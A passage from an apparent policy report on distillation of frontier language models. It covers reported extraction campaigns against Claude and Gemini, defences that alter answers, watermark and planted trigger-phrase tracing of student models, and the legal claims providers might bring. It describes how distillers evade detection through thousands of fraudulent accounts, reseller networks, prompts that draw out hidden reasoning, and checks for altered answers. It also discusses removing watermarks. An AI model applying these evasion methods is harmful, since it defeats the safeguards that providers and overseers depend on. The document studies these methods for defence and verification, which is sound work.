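Providers can also refuse to serve certain customers. Anthropic, for example, bans commercial access from China and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. New API customers may start with lower limits while they build a record, which slows attempts to exploit a batch of new accounts.

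These checks fail when someone other than the distiller holds the account. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and say that Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The network replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one.

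Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. This should help against fake customers, but it would do less against a real contractor or university that buys access under its own name and passes the answers to a ministry. A regional ban covers only the countries that a provider or its government already distrusts.

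### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's report of 23 February 2026 is the best public record of what monitoring can reveal. In it, the company accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
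| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as when it arrived and from where. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

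Coordination among the DeepSeek accounts helped reveal them. They sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading requests across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. One technique was to ask Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Anthropic says it recognises distillation by the pattern across many requests. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Jiang writes that a provider cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. That may be true of a single query, but it seems too pessimistic about a large campaign.

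Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so MiniMax still had plenty of working accounts at that point. Anthropic does not say how many of the 13 million exchanges had taken place when it noticed the campaign, or whether it left some accounts open to watch them.

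Judging by the averages, rate limits probably played little part in catching anyone. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. At 4,000 tokens per exchange, the average account would have received about 2.7 million tokens, which the current Start limit allows in less than seven minutes. Some accounts must have done far more than others, but a company with this many accounts doesn't need to run any of them at the rate limit.

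DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only about 1% of the total, but about 30 times the number of answers in the Shanghai experiment. A narrow military project could therefore be much smaller than the smallest campaign Anthropic described.

The report warrants caution because Anthropic competes with all three companies, used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, and did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic could also count only the campaigns it had noticed. By October 2026 it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The increase could reflect more distillation, better detection, or both.

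Moonshot may have kept collecting Claude's answers for months after Anthropic caught it and publicly accused it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In testimony in April 2026, Toner still named Claude 4.7 as Anthropic's cutting-edge model, so Fable 5 presumably came out later.

### Google's report and the agencies' advice

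Google published its findings eleven days before Anthropic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google normally shows users only a summary of the reasoning. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning, but it does not say what share of the prompts failed.

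Google attributed attempts to extract Gemini's abilities to private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks, although those groups used Gemini for phishing, research and coding. This is mildly reassuring about military distillation, but a ministry working through a contractor or a university would probably have shown up in Google's data as a private customer.

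The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three measures to American AI companies. The first is better detection, including watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more heavily than their price would suggest. The second is subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The third is sharing intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access, because distillers spread their requests over many providers so that each sees only part of a campaign.

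Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The White House plans to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

Better detection will also produce more false alarms. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, lists the common methods of unauthorised distillation and notes that each also has harmless uses. For example, companies routinely use strong models to grade weaker models' answers in testing. Toner told senators that many steps providers might take against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers too.

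The White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves, Axios reports. This could be a problem for a company that needs answers from every new American model to stay competitive. It would matter less to a ministry whose distilled model already met its needs, because the ministry would still have the model if its accounts were closed.

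### Hiding the reasoning and altering the answers

Some defences leave the account open and try to make the answers less useful for training. Jiang's test of removing the working, described earlier, was one of nine such experiments, all of which used a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the strongest version of each type of defence. The last column gives the score for the teacher's altered answers, which shows how much quality ordinary customers would lose.

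| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Only removing the reasoning steps from answers did much damage to the student model. Giving wrong answers to nearly a third of the questions harmed ordinary customers far more than the distiller, although it lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. None of the defences had much effect on the student's programming performance.

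The teacher's fall to 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working after a model has finished should leave its final answer unchanged. The procedure may have damaged some answers or left them in a form the scoring program could not read. If so, the experiment exaggerates how much hiding a model's reasoning harms its users, and perhaps also how much it hinders distillation. Companies that hide the trace still return a full answer and often a summary, so their customers probably lose very little, and a distiller gets more to train on than a bare answer.

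Jiang used one pair of models from the same family, and an unsophisticated distiller that trained on everything it received. Defences might work better when the teacher and student are less alike. They would probably work worse against a more careful distiller, which could filter out many of the wrong answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

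The agencies advise altering answers only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. But anyone wrongly suspected would get subtly worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if the customer were a hospital or an engineering firm. Google says its real-time defences can make student models worse, and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards with the same aim. Neither company has published measurements of how well they work.

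### What an international agency could learn from the logs

An international agency would be more interested in detecting distillation than in stopping it. If a ministry had queried a declared model through its API, the provider's logs might be the only evidence outside the ministry's control.

The logs belong to the provider, however, and contain customers' source code, contracts and medical notes. Few customers would accept foreign inspectors reading them. For other sensitive information, such as test results, Toner suggests having an independent auditor examine it on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. The same arrangement could work for logs. Inspectors might not need to read many prompts, since Anthropic relied heavily on metadata to identify the companies behind the three distillation campaigns against it.

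But metadata alone would not distinguish distillation from, say, a large translation project. Somebody would have to look at the prompts. The provider could do this and pass on only the suspicious cases, but the agency would then be relying on the provider's judgement. Some prompts would also be missing, because providers let certain business customers opt out of prompt storage.

Even complete logs would show only that somebody had collected answers, not that they had trained a model on them. This is also the main weakness in OpenAI's case against DeepSeek. Anthropic had some help from public information, such as MiniMax's product plans and the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. A ministry would probably publish neither, and might never show its model to anyone.

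Besides using published datasets like the Notre Dame one, the ministry might buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks. Here too, the provider's logs would lead only to the original customer.

Logs would be least useful to inspectors when a ministry, with the provider's help, distils a model from its own country. If the model ran on a classified military network, the government might hold the only logs. Most governments would surely refuse to show inspectors everything their army had asked the model, because that could reveal its plans and weaknesses.

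### Would a duty to report help?

The best argument for monitoring is that a treaty could make providers do more of it. States could require providers to verify their customers, keep logs for a set period, and report suspicious bulk use to the agency, much as banks must report suspicious payments. Inspectors would use these reports as leads, not as proof.

Providers now choose what to disclose, and American companies mostly disclose campaigns by their Chinese rivals. A reporting duty would apply whoever the customer was. If it also covered resellers, a ministry would have to leave false documents behind or persuade a real company to front for it to hide its involvement, and either would give inspectors something to investigate. The agency could also combine reports from providers in different countries, as the American agencies want companies to do at home.

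Early reports would be especially valuable. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the new model came out. If a provider reported a ministry at the same stage, the agency could ask the state to explain the purchases while the training data still existed.

Deciding what providers must report would be difficult. If they reported every customer that used more than four billion tokens, the amount the smaller training run needs, OpenAI alone would have had to report over 9,000 organisations by 2025, far too many to investigate. A limit of a trillion tokens would have produced fewer than 200 reports, but a customer could use almost 250 times what that run needs without being reported. Providers would do better to look for large numbers of similar prompts, as Anthropic does, and to report any bulk use by armed forces and their contractors, although they would still miss a ministry that needed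 only 5,000 answers.

A duty to report would also work only where a government was willing to enforce it. It could be quite effective against a ministry that used a foreign provider based in a member state. If the ministry used a domestic provider, the government responsible for enforcing the rule would be the one breaking it. A ministry could also avoid the system entirely by downloading an open model and using it as the teacher on its own computers, where no provider would keep logs.

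## Can a finished student be traced to its teacher?

Inspectors without useful logs would have to look for signs of the teacher in the student itself. Researchers have developed several tests, and the best work well in the laboratory. But every test requires access to the student, most require help from the teacher's owner, and none can show how the student's developer got the teacher's answers.

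### Watermarks that pass to the student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) gives the example of Claude picking "overcast" instead of "grey" to describe the weather. No single choice looks odd, but over a long passage someone with the secret key can see that the favoured words turn up more often than chance would explain.

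GumbelMax, a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in 2022, shows how this can work without making the text worse. The model first gives every candidate token *a* a probability *p(a)*, as usual. The software then combines the secret key with the last few tokens to calculate a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model writes the token

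$$y = \arg\max_a \; r_a^{\,1/p(a)}$$

Averaged over many keys, each token still appears in proportion to its probability. But the tokens the model writes tend to have high values of *r*, and anyone with the key can recalculate *r* to check for this.

A student trained on marked text picks up some of the text's preferences for certain tokens. Tom Sander and colleagues demonstrated this for language models in 2024 and called the students "radioactive", a term from earlier work on marked images. Their test counts the favoured tokens in a suspect model's answers. Because which tokens are favoured depends on the preceding tokens, the test works only where the student repeats short sequences that also occur in the teacher's marked text.

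Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, found a more sensitive method. The inspector collects about 1,900 answers from the suspect and runs them through a small reference model, calculating how that model's weights would have to shift to make the answers more likely. The teacher's owner supplies answers written under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers, and the inspector calculates a shift for each key in the same way. After removing whatever unmarked models also have in common, such as the subject and format, the inspector ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their shifts match the suspect's. The result is a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would do at least as well by luck:

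$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoy keys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1{,}000}$$

If the real key comes first, *p* is 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students built from 24 base models, each trained on 1,900 worked answers to mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method caught 29% and 1.3% in the same two settings. Most of the students their method missed had failed to learn the mathematics, which is encouraging because such students pose no threat. At least one was a clear exception: an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 87% of a set of school problems correctly but was caught only 24% of the time when the watermark depended on three tokens.

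The method depends heavily on asking the student about the kind of material it was trained on. In one experiment it caught 96% of students when the questions came from the same collection as their training problems, 3% when the questions were school word problems, and none when the questions were about code. Inspectors would therefore need a fairly good idea of what the ministry had distilled. When the watermark depended on three tokens, the test also did no better than chance if 10% or less of the training examples were watermarked.

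Later training can also hide the mark. After the students had trained further on unmarked reasoning examples, their answers showed almost no trace of it, but it remained in their weights. In the easiest setting, a test that used the weights together with the teacher's original answers identified 82% of these students at a 1% false-positive rate. Further reinforcement learning barely affected detection. Other researchers are studying how to remove watermarks deliberately, so results that assume the developer does not suspect a watermark are probably optimistic.

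Some commercial models already carry watermarks. Anthropic began marking the text of new Claude models in August 2026 to comply with European transparency rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). It is also adding watermarks to older models, although six of these may not carry the mark reliably at every setting, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark is meant to label AI-written text. Chang and colleagues did not test it, so it is unclear how well it would survive in a student model. Answers that a ministry collected before a provider began marking them would contain no watermark.

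### A planted phrase

Another kind of watermark teaches the student a secret response. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), the teacher's owner chooses an arbitrary trigger and target. A second model adds the pair to 10% of the teacher's reasoning traces in the form "trigger = target". A student trained on the traces learns the association, so an inspector can give a suspect model the trigger and check whether its reply contains the target.

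This method takes far fewer questions than the one based on word choice. With 20 questions, Ma and colleagues detected the phrase in at least 99% of trials for all three of their students, which had between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. With five questions, the rate fell to 55% for one student but stayed at 98% or more for the other two. The false-alarm rate was 2% for one student and zero for the others. An older method that replaced words with synonyms also detected nearly every student, but at 20 questions it flagged almost every unmarked model too, so it could not reliably tell the two apart.

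Each figure comes from 100 trials that used different questions, apparently on the same few models. The figures therefore measure how consistently those models behaved, but not how often an unrelated model would give the secret response. Still, if the phrase is arbitrary enough, coincidence is hard to believe, and a state would struggle to explain why its logistics model completed a meaningless phrase invented by an American company.

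The drawbacks are mostly practical. The provider has to put the phrase into answers that ordinary customers read, or guess which customers are distillers. If it hides its reasoning traces, it has to plant the phrase in the summary or the answer, and Ma and colleagues did not test either placement. Once anyone presents the phrase as evidence, every other developer can search its own training data for it.

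### Comparing models without a watermark

If the teacher's answers carried no mark, inspectors could still ask whether the student resembles the teacher more than it should. In *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a preliminary study, the auditor trains two groups of comparison models from the same base model. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning and the other only from reference answers, without the teacher. The auditor then measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning on a given question. One of the measures is the average log-probability

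$$g = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(t_\ell)$$

where the teacher's reasoning has *L* tokens, and *p(t)* is the probability that the model being tested gives to each of them. The suspect gets a score on every question, and the auditor adds up the evidence:

$$\Lambda = \sum_i \log \frac{P(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{P(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

The probabilities in the fraction come from the two groups of comparison models. A large *Λ* means the suspect behaves more like the distilled group.

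A single question barely distinguished the two groups, but 500 questions together separated them perfectly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and students built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02.

The figure of 0.02 is the lowest p-value possible with 50 independent comparison models (1/51). Reaching 0.001 would take 999 such models. Finding no false alarms among 50 models is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

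A bigger problem is that Chen and Du trained their innocent models on reference answers, without any model's reasoning. A ministry might have legitimately trained its student on reasoning from an open model, and that student could look much more like the declared teacher than any of their innocent models do. Until someone tests such cases, it is hard to know whether the method detects a particular teacher or mostly detects training on reasoning traces. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect was trained in the same way as the comparison models, and that the auditor has logs of the questions used for training. An inspector without those logs would be no closer to tracing the student.

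*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a related test for a different kind of descent, mainly that of models that inherited another model's weights. The test compares a suspect model's outputs with those of possible parents, using unrelated models as a baseline. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. Applied to the ministry's student, it would more likely identify the base model than the teacher. That would help an agency only if some state had declared the base model.

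### When a model gives another model's name

The crudest test is to ask a model who made it. In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign that the model had been trained on data from Anthropic.

A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. A language model has no independent knowledge of its maker and gives the name that its training has made most likely. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT, so Moonshot's model could have learned the name from those pages without anyone at Moonshot querying Claude. Developers can also train a model to give any name they choose, so a ministry that had distilled Claude could easily produce a student that never mentioned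 it.

Lee and colleagues made this approach more systematic in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). They used prompts meant to make models contradict themselves about their identity, and separately measured how similar different models' answers were. They reported high degrees of distillation in most well-known models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. Chen and Du object that such methods produce a score or ranking, but no error rate for a specific teacher and suspected student. An agency could use the scores or rankings to decide which models to examine first.

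### Bessent's claim about watermarks

On 21 July 2026, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American watermarks were being found in many Chinese models. Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* gives no evidence for the claim, and Bessent did not identify the models, the watermarks or the test used to detect them. According to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), he said in the same interview that the US could impose sanctions if it found theft.

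The US government does not appear to have published evidence of such watermarks since. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

Bessent probably did not mean Anthropic's watermark for Claude, because Anthropic announced it in August. Google had described its own text watermark in 2024, so a real watermark finding is possible. But he may have been using "watermark" loosely. In an October interview reported by 張 (2026), in *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫*, he pointed out that Kimi identifies itself as Claude, which is not a watermark.

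He also said in October that Kimi had sometimes sent the Chinese military's weapons plans to Anthropic. Training on Claude's outputs would not cause a model to do that. If it happened, the more likely explanation is that a service forwarded users' requests to Claude under another name. Such a service could also correctly tell its users that they were talking to Claude.

### What inspectors would need

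| Test | From the teacher's owner | From the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in word choice | Secret key, and new answers written under it and the decoys | About 1,900 answers on the right subject |
| Planted phrase | The trigger and target | Between 5 and 20 answers |
| Comparison models | Logs of the suspect's queries, and the teacher's reasoning | Its predictions of the teacher's tokens, and knowledge of its base model |
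| Asking its name | Nothing | A few answers |

A foreign company that suspected a ministry of distilling its model would probably cooperate with the agency. A domestic company helping its own ministry could turn off the watermark for that customer. The agency could still compare the student with a copy of the teacher, if the treaty gave it one, but it would have no query logs.

If the student runs on a closed military network, none of these tests can begin until the state lets inspectors in. Tests that use only the student's answers have a diplomatic advantage because the state would not have to hand over the weights or explain its training data. An official could type in the inspectors' questions and remove anything sensitive from the replies. The inspectors would still have to verify that the model answering was the one the ministry actually used.

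The agency should also hold a copy of the key before any dispute arises. The p-value is valid only if the owner fixed the key in advance, because an owner who could choose among 1,000 keys afterward could pick the one that happened to match best. Owners could deposit a sealed copy with the agency when their state declares the teacher.

### How many flags would be false?

Even with a good test, many accusations will be false if few of the models tested are distilled. Suppose an agency audits 200 models, of which 10 are distilled from a declared teacher. If the test correctly flags all 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 190, about four of the 14 flags are false.

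In general, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where *π* is the share of audited models that are distilled, *t* is the share of those that the test catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table applies this to the error rates in the two October 2026 studies, assuming that they would hold outside the laboratory.

| Distilled models among the 200 | Test | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
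|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 10 | 3.8 | 72% |
| 10 | Catches 79%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 7.9 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 1 | Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 1 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 1 | Catches 79%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

The stricter test misses about two of the 10 distilled models but is much safer to act on. If distillation is rare, most flags from the looser test are wrong.

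These figures assume the agency checks each model against one teacher. With 10 declared teachers, it would make 2,000 comparisons. A false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 40 false flags, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about two.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the agency does with a flag. A 2% rate seems good enough for a confidential request for documents, since a mistake would only irritate an innocent state and take up some of its time. A public accusation could lead to sanctions, and a few false ones might permanently discredit the agency. If the agency made 2,000 comparisons a year and would tolerate one false accusation a decade, it would need a rate of about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%.

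The published experiments do not reach that level. The ranking method could in principle, but it would need about 20,000 keys instead of 1,000. Chang and colleagues had the teacher answer 512 questions under each key, so the owner would have to generate about 10 million answers. That is expensive but possible, and the agency could reserve the strict test for models that had failed a cheaper one. Chen and Du's method would require training about 20,000 comparison models to reach the same level, which is much less practical.

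### Innocent matches

A lower error rate reduces chance matches, but a real match can still be innocent. A watermark match shows only that the suspect model was trained on the teacher's text. Its developer may not have bought that text through an API, broken any terms of use, or even known whose text it was.

A student may have picked up its teacher's answers from the web, as DeepSeek's researchers say happened with V3-Base. Human-written text can carry the watermark too. Axios points out that a press office could end up with a watermarked press release after using Claude only to tidy up or translate its own draft. *Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, makes a similar distinction in its title.

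Accidental contamination from the web should rarely trigger the word-choice test, which did no better than chance when 10% or less of the fine-tuning data carried the mark. A strong match therefore suggests that the teacher's text made up a large part of what the student learned about that subject. Contamination is more likely to trigger the planted-phrase test, because that test worked when only 10% of the data was marked, and nobody has established the minimum share it needs.

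Published datasets are harder to rule out as the source of a watermark match. A developer could train a student entirely on the code summaries that the Notre Dame researchers collected from GPT-3.5. If OpenAI had watermarked those summaries, the match could be as strong as if the developer had queried GPT-3.5 directly.

The signal may also pass through a chain of students, for example if a company distils a declared model and a ministry then builds on the published student. Such chains form easily, and the teacher in Chang and colleagues' main experiment was itself a student of DeepSeek-R1. They measured only how well a watermark passes from a teacher to its direct students, so it is unclear how many further generations it would survive.

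Inspectors could separate some of these cases by running the same test on the student's base model. If the base model matched about as strongly as the student, the signal probably came from the base model. If only the student matched, the teacher's text must have entered during the ministry's own training, though it could have come from a public dataset or an intermediate model.

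## Do terms of service give anyone a claim on the student?

Matching a student to its teacher would not give anyone the right to inspect the student. AI companies' contracts forbid some kinds of training on a model's answers, and in practice a company may have a claim against a customer who breaks that promise. But the contracts don't make the company the student's owner or give an international agency any authority over the student.

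### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google's terms for the Gemini API also forbid using it to "develop models that compete with the Services".

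All three clauses are about competition, and none bans training on a model's answers in general. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) explicitly let customers train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they did not distribute or sell those models. The *Services Agreement* still has a "Permitted Exception", presumably for much the same purpose.

A model that sorts intelligence reports and stays on a ministry's network would closely fit the 2023 exception. A general planning assistant is a harder case. OpenAI sells to armed forces, so it could argue that the student replaced a product the ministry would otherwise have bought. The ministry could reply that it doesn't compete with anyone because it sells nothing, and a court might accept either argument.

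Other rules are more likely to apply to a military student model. Cheung notes that OpenAI prohibits national-security and intelligence uses it has not approved. Anthropic's terms include a Usage Policy and a Supported Regions Policy. The regional rules would cover the social-media classifier that researchers at North University of China trained with Claude's help, even if the classifier does not compete with Claude.

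But these rules govern how customers use the teacher. Unit 96941 probably kept sensitive code away from GPT-3.5 and planned to process it only with its own student. OpenAI could argue that the whole project was a national-security use, but the clause doesn't fit the case well.

### Suing for breach of contract

A provider can sue for breach only if somebody accepted its terms, and that may not have been the ministry.

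| How the ministry got the answers | Who may have broken a promise to the provider |
|---|---|
| Through its own account | The ministry |
| Through a contractor or reseller | The contractor or reseller |
| From a published dataset | At most, whoever collected or published it |
| From a domestic provider that waived its terms | Nobody |

In the second case, the provider might also accuse the ministry of inducing the breach, but it would have to prove that the ministry knew about the contract. In the last two cases, the provider would have no contract claim against the ministry.

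Even a customer who clearly accepted the terms might have a defence. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that American courts would enforce many of these clauses. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. If copyright law lets anyone copy a model's answers, a company arguably cannot prohibit that copying through standard terms that every customer has to accept.

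Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim. Other American courts have enforced contracts that restrict copying, so the outcome of a model provider's claim could depend on where it sued.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses. That would help a provider with a claim against a ministry, since the bans on harmful uses are the terms most likely to cover a military student model.

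A provider that won its case might not gain much, however. The usual remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the provider's loss, and a ministry that paid for its answers and never sold its student would have caused little measurable loss. A judge might order the ministry to stop collecting answers, but ordering it to delete the student would be a much bigger step.

The provider would also struggle to argue that the student contains its property. Anthropic assigns any interest it has in Claude's outputs to the customer, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. So the customer owns the training data and has only promised not to use it in certain ways.

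AI companies have seemed reluctant to test these clauses in court. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no developer had gone to court for money or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms but did not announce a lawsuit, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*.

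### Copyright

A copyright claim would not depend on who accepted the terms, because copyright binds everybody. But the provider would have to own a copyright in the answers. American law requires a human author, and a model's answers to a ministry's questions usually have none. If the ministry's staff contributed enough to count as authors, the rights would presumably belong to them or the ministry. A provider that had assigned its interest in the outputs would have given away any rights it had.

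Another problem is that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea or method itself. A student that learns how to break down a logistics problem has taken a method, and it may never repeat a sentence the teacher wrote.

Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid this argument. They defend training on other people's text as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a case about books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and Lichtenberg reports that many commentators saw some irony in its complaint about distillation. If Anthropic persuaded a court that training on Claude's answers infringed copyright, the ruling would give authors suing AI companies a useful precedent.

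### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a company sells to the public don't obviously qualify. A hidden reasoning trace is more likely to qualify because the provider withholds it.

The company would also have to show that the distiller obtained the secret by improper means. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law, misrepresentation is improper but reverse engineering is not. A distiller that opened its account honestly could argue that it had only studied a product it bought, but that argument would be harder to make for one that used thousands of fake accounts. Whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security.

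A trade secret claim, if it succeeded, would come closest to reaching the student. A judge can order a defendant to stop using a stolen secret, and might extend the order to a model that embodies it. The provider would have to show which secret the student had learned, and that would be difficult with current tracing methods.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken this law, because his job gave him access to the database, even though his department prohibited such searches. A customer who has a genuine account but misuses the model's answers has probably not broken the law either.

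Someone who lies about their identity to get around a regional ban, or returns under a false name after the provider has banned them, faces more legal risk under the Act. Just Security says the Act may fit the reported Chinese campaigns better than trade-secret law does, but that criminal charges against people in China would probably be hard to enforce. The Act addresses the intrusion and the resulting losses, so a conviction would not affect the student model.

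The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, concludes that neither law is likely to be enough against large, state-linked campaigns. Both laws work best against fraud, and a ministry that bought a modest number of answers through an honest contractor would have committed much less fraud than DeepSeek allegedly did.

### A Chinese proposal for compulsory licences

Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, reviewed the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found their clauses against distillation practically unenforceable. According to Cheung, Han's main reason is that copyright protects expression, while distillation copies what a model does.

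Han is probably right about copyright, but people can agree by contract not to do things that copyright law allows, and some courts enforce those agreements. A better case for his conclusion would combine the American doctrine that copyright law can override contracts with the difficulty of enforcing an American judgment in China.

Han also proposes that China create compulsory licences, which would let a Chinese developer distil a foreign model for a set fee even if the owner objected. He presents this as a defence against AI hegemony and "malicious monopolies".

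Governments have long used compulsory licences for patented medicines. The patent holder has already published the invention, and a local factory can make the drug without the holder's help. But distillation through an API needs a continuing supply of answers from the owner's servers. China could declare the training lawful on its own territory, but it could not easily make an American company supply those answers. A compulsory licence would be more useful for answers that developers had already collected or could get through resellers.

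Han does not appear to have intended it, but such a system might be very useful to an international agency. If developers had to register and pay for each foreign teacher, the register would record which students came from which models, though a military developer would presumably ask for an exemption.

### Licences that claim students

Some licences for openly published models are written to cover students. BigScience, an international research project, released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that defines "derivatives of the model" to include any model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" to make it perform like BLOOM. The definition explicitly covers distillation, including training on synthetic data. Anyone who distributes a derivative must also pass on the licence's use restrictions.

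Google's 2024 terms for its open Gemma models use nearly the same definition. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 is less restrictive. Anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must give it a name that begins with "Llama". Earlier Llama licences prohibited using the outputs to improve other large language models.

| Licence | What it covers | What the student's developer must do |
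|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Models trained on outputs to perform similarly | Pass on the restrictions on use |
| Gemma, 2024 terms | The same | Pass on the restrictions on use |
| Llama 3.1 | Distributed models trained on its outputs | Begin the name with "Llama" |

These definitions show that drafters can write "derivative" to include a model that inherits only behaviour, but the wording can still fail. A ministry might say that its narrow classifier was never meant to "perform similarly" to a general chatbot. Meta's naming rule applies only to models that are distributed, so a student that stays on a military network would not need a new name.

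More basically, a licence binds only people who accept it or need the permission it grants. Gemma's terms treat student models as derivatives, but not the outputs themselves. A researcher could therefore publish a large collection of Gemma's answers without attaching the terms. Someone who trained a model on that collection might never have accepted them, and would not need Google's permission if the answers have no copyright.

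A ministry can also choose a teacher model whose licence permits distillation. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows people to train other models on its outputs. If an agency relied on private licences, each developer would decide whether the students of its models fell under international oversight.

### American attempts to add public law

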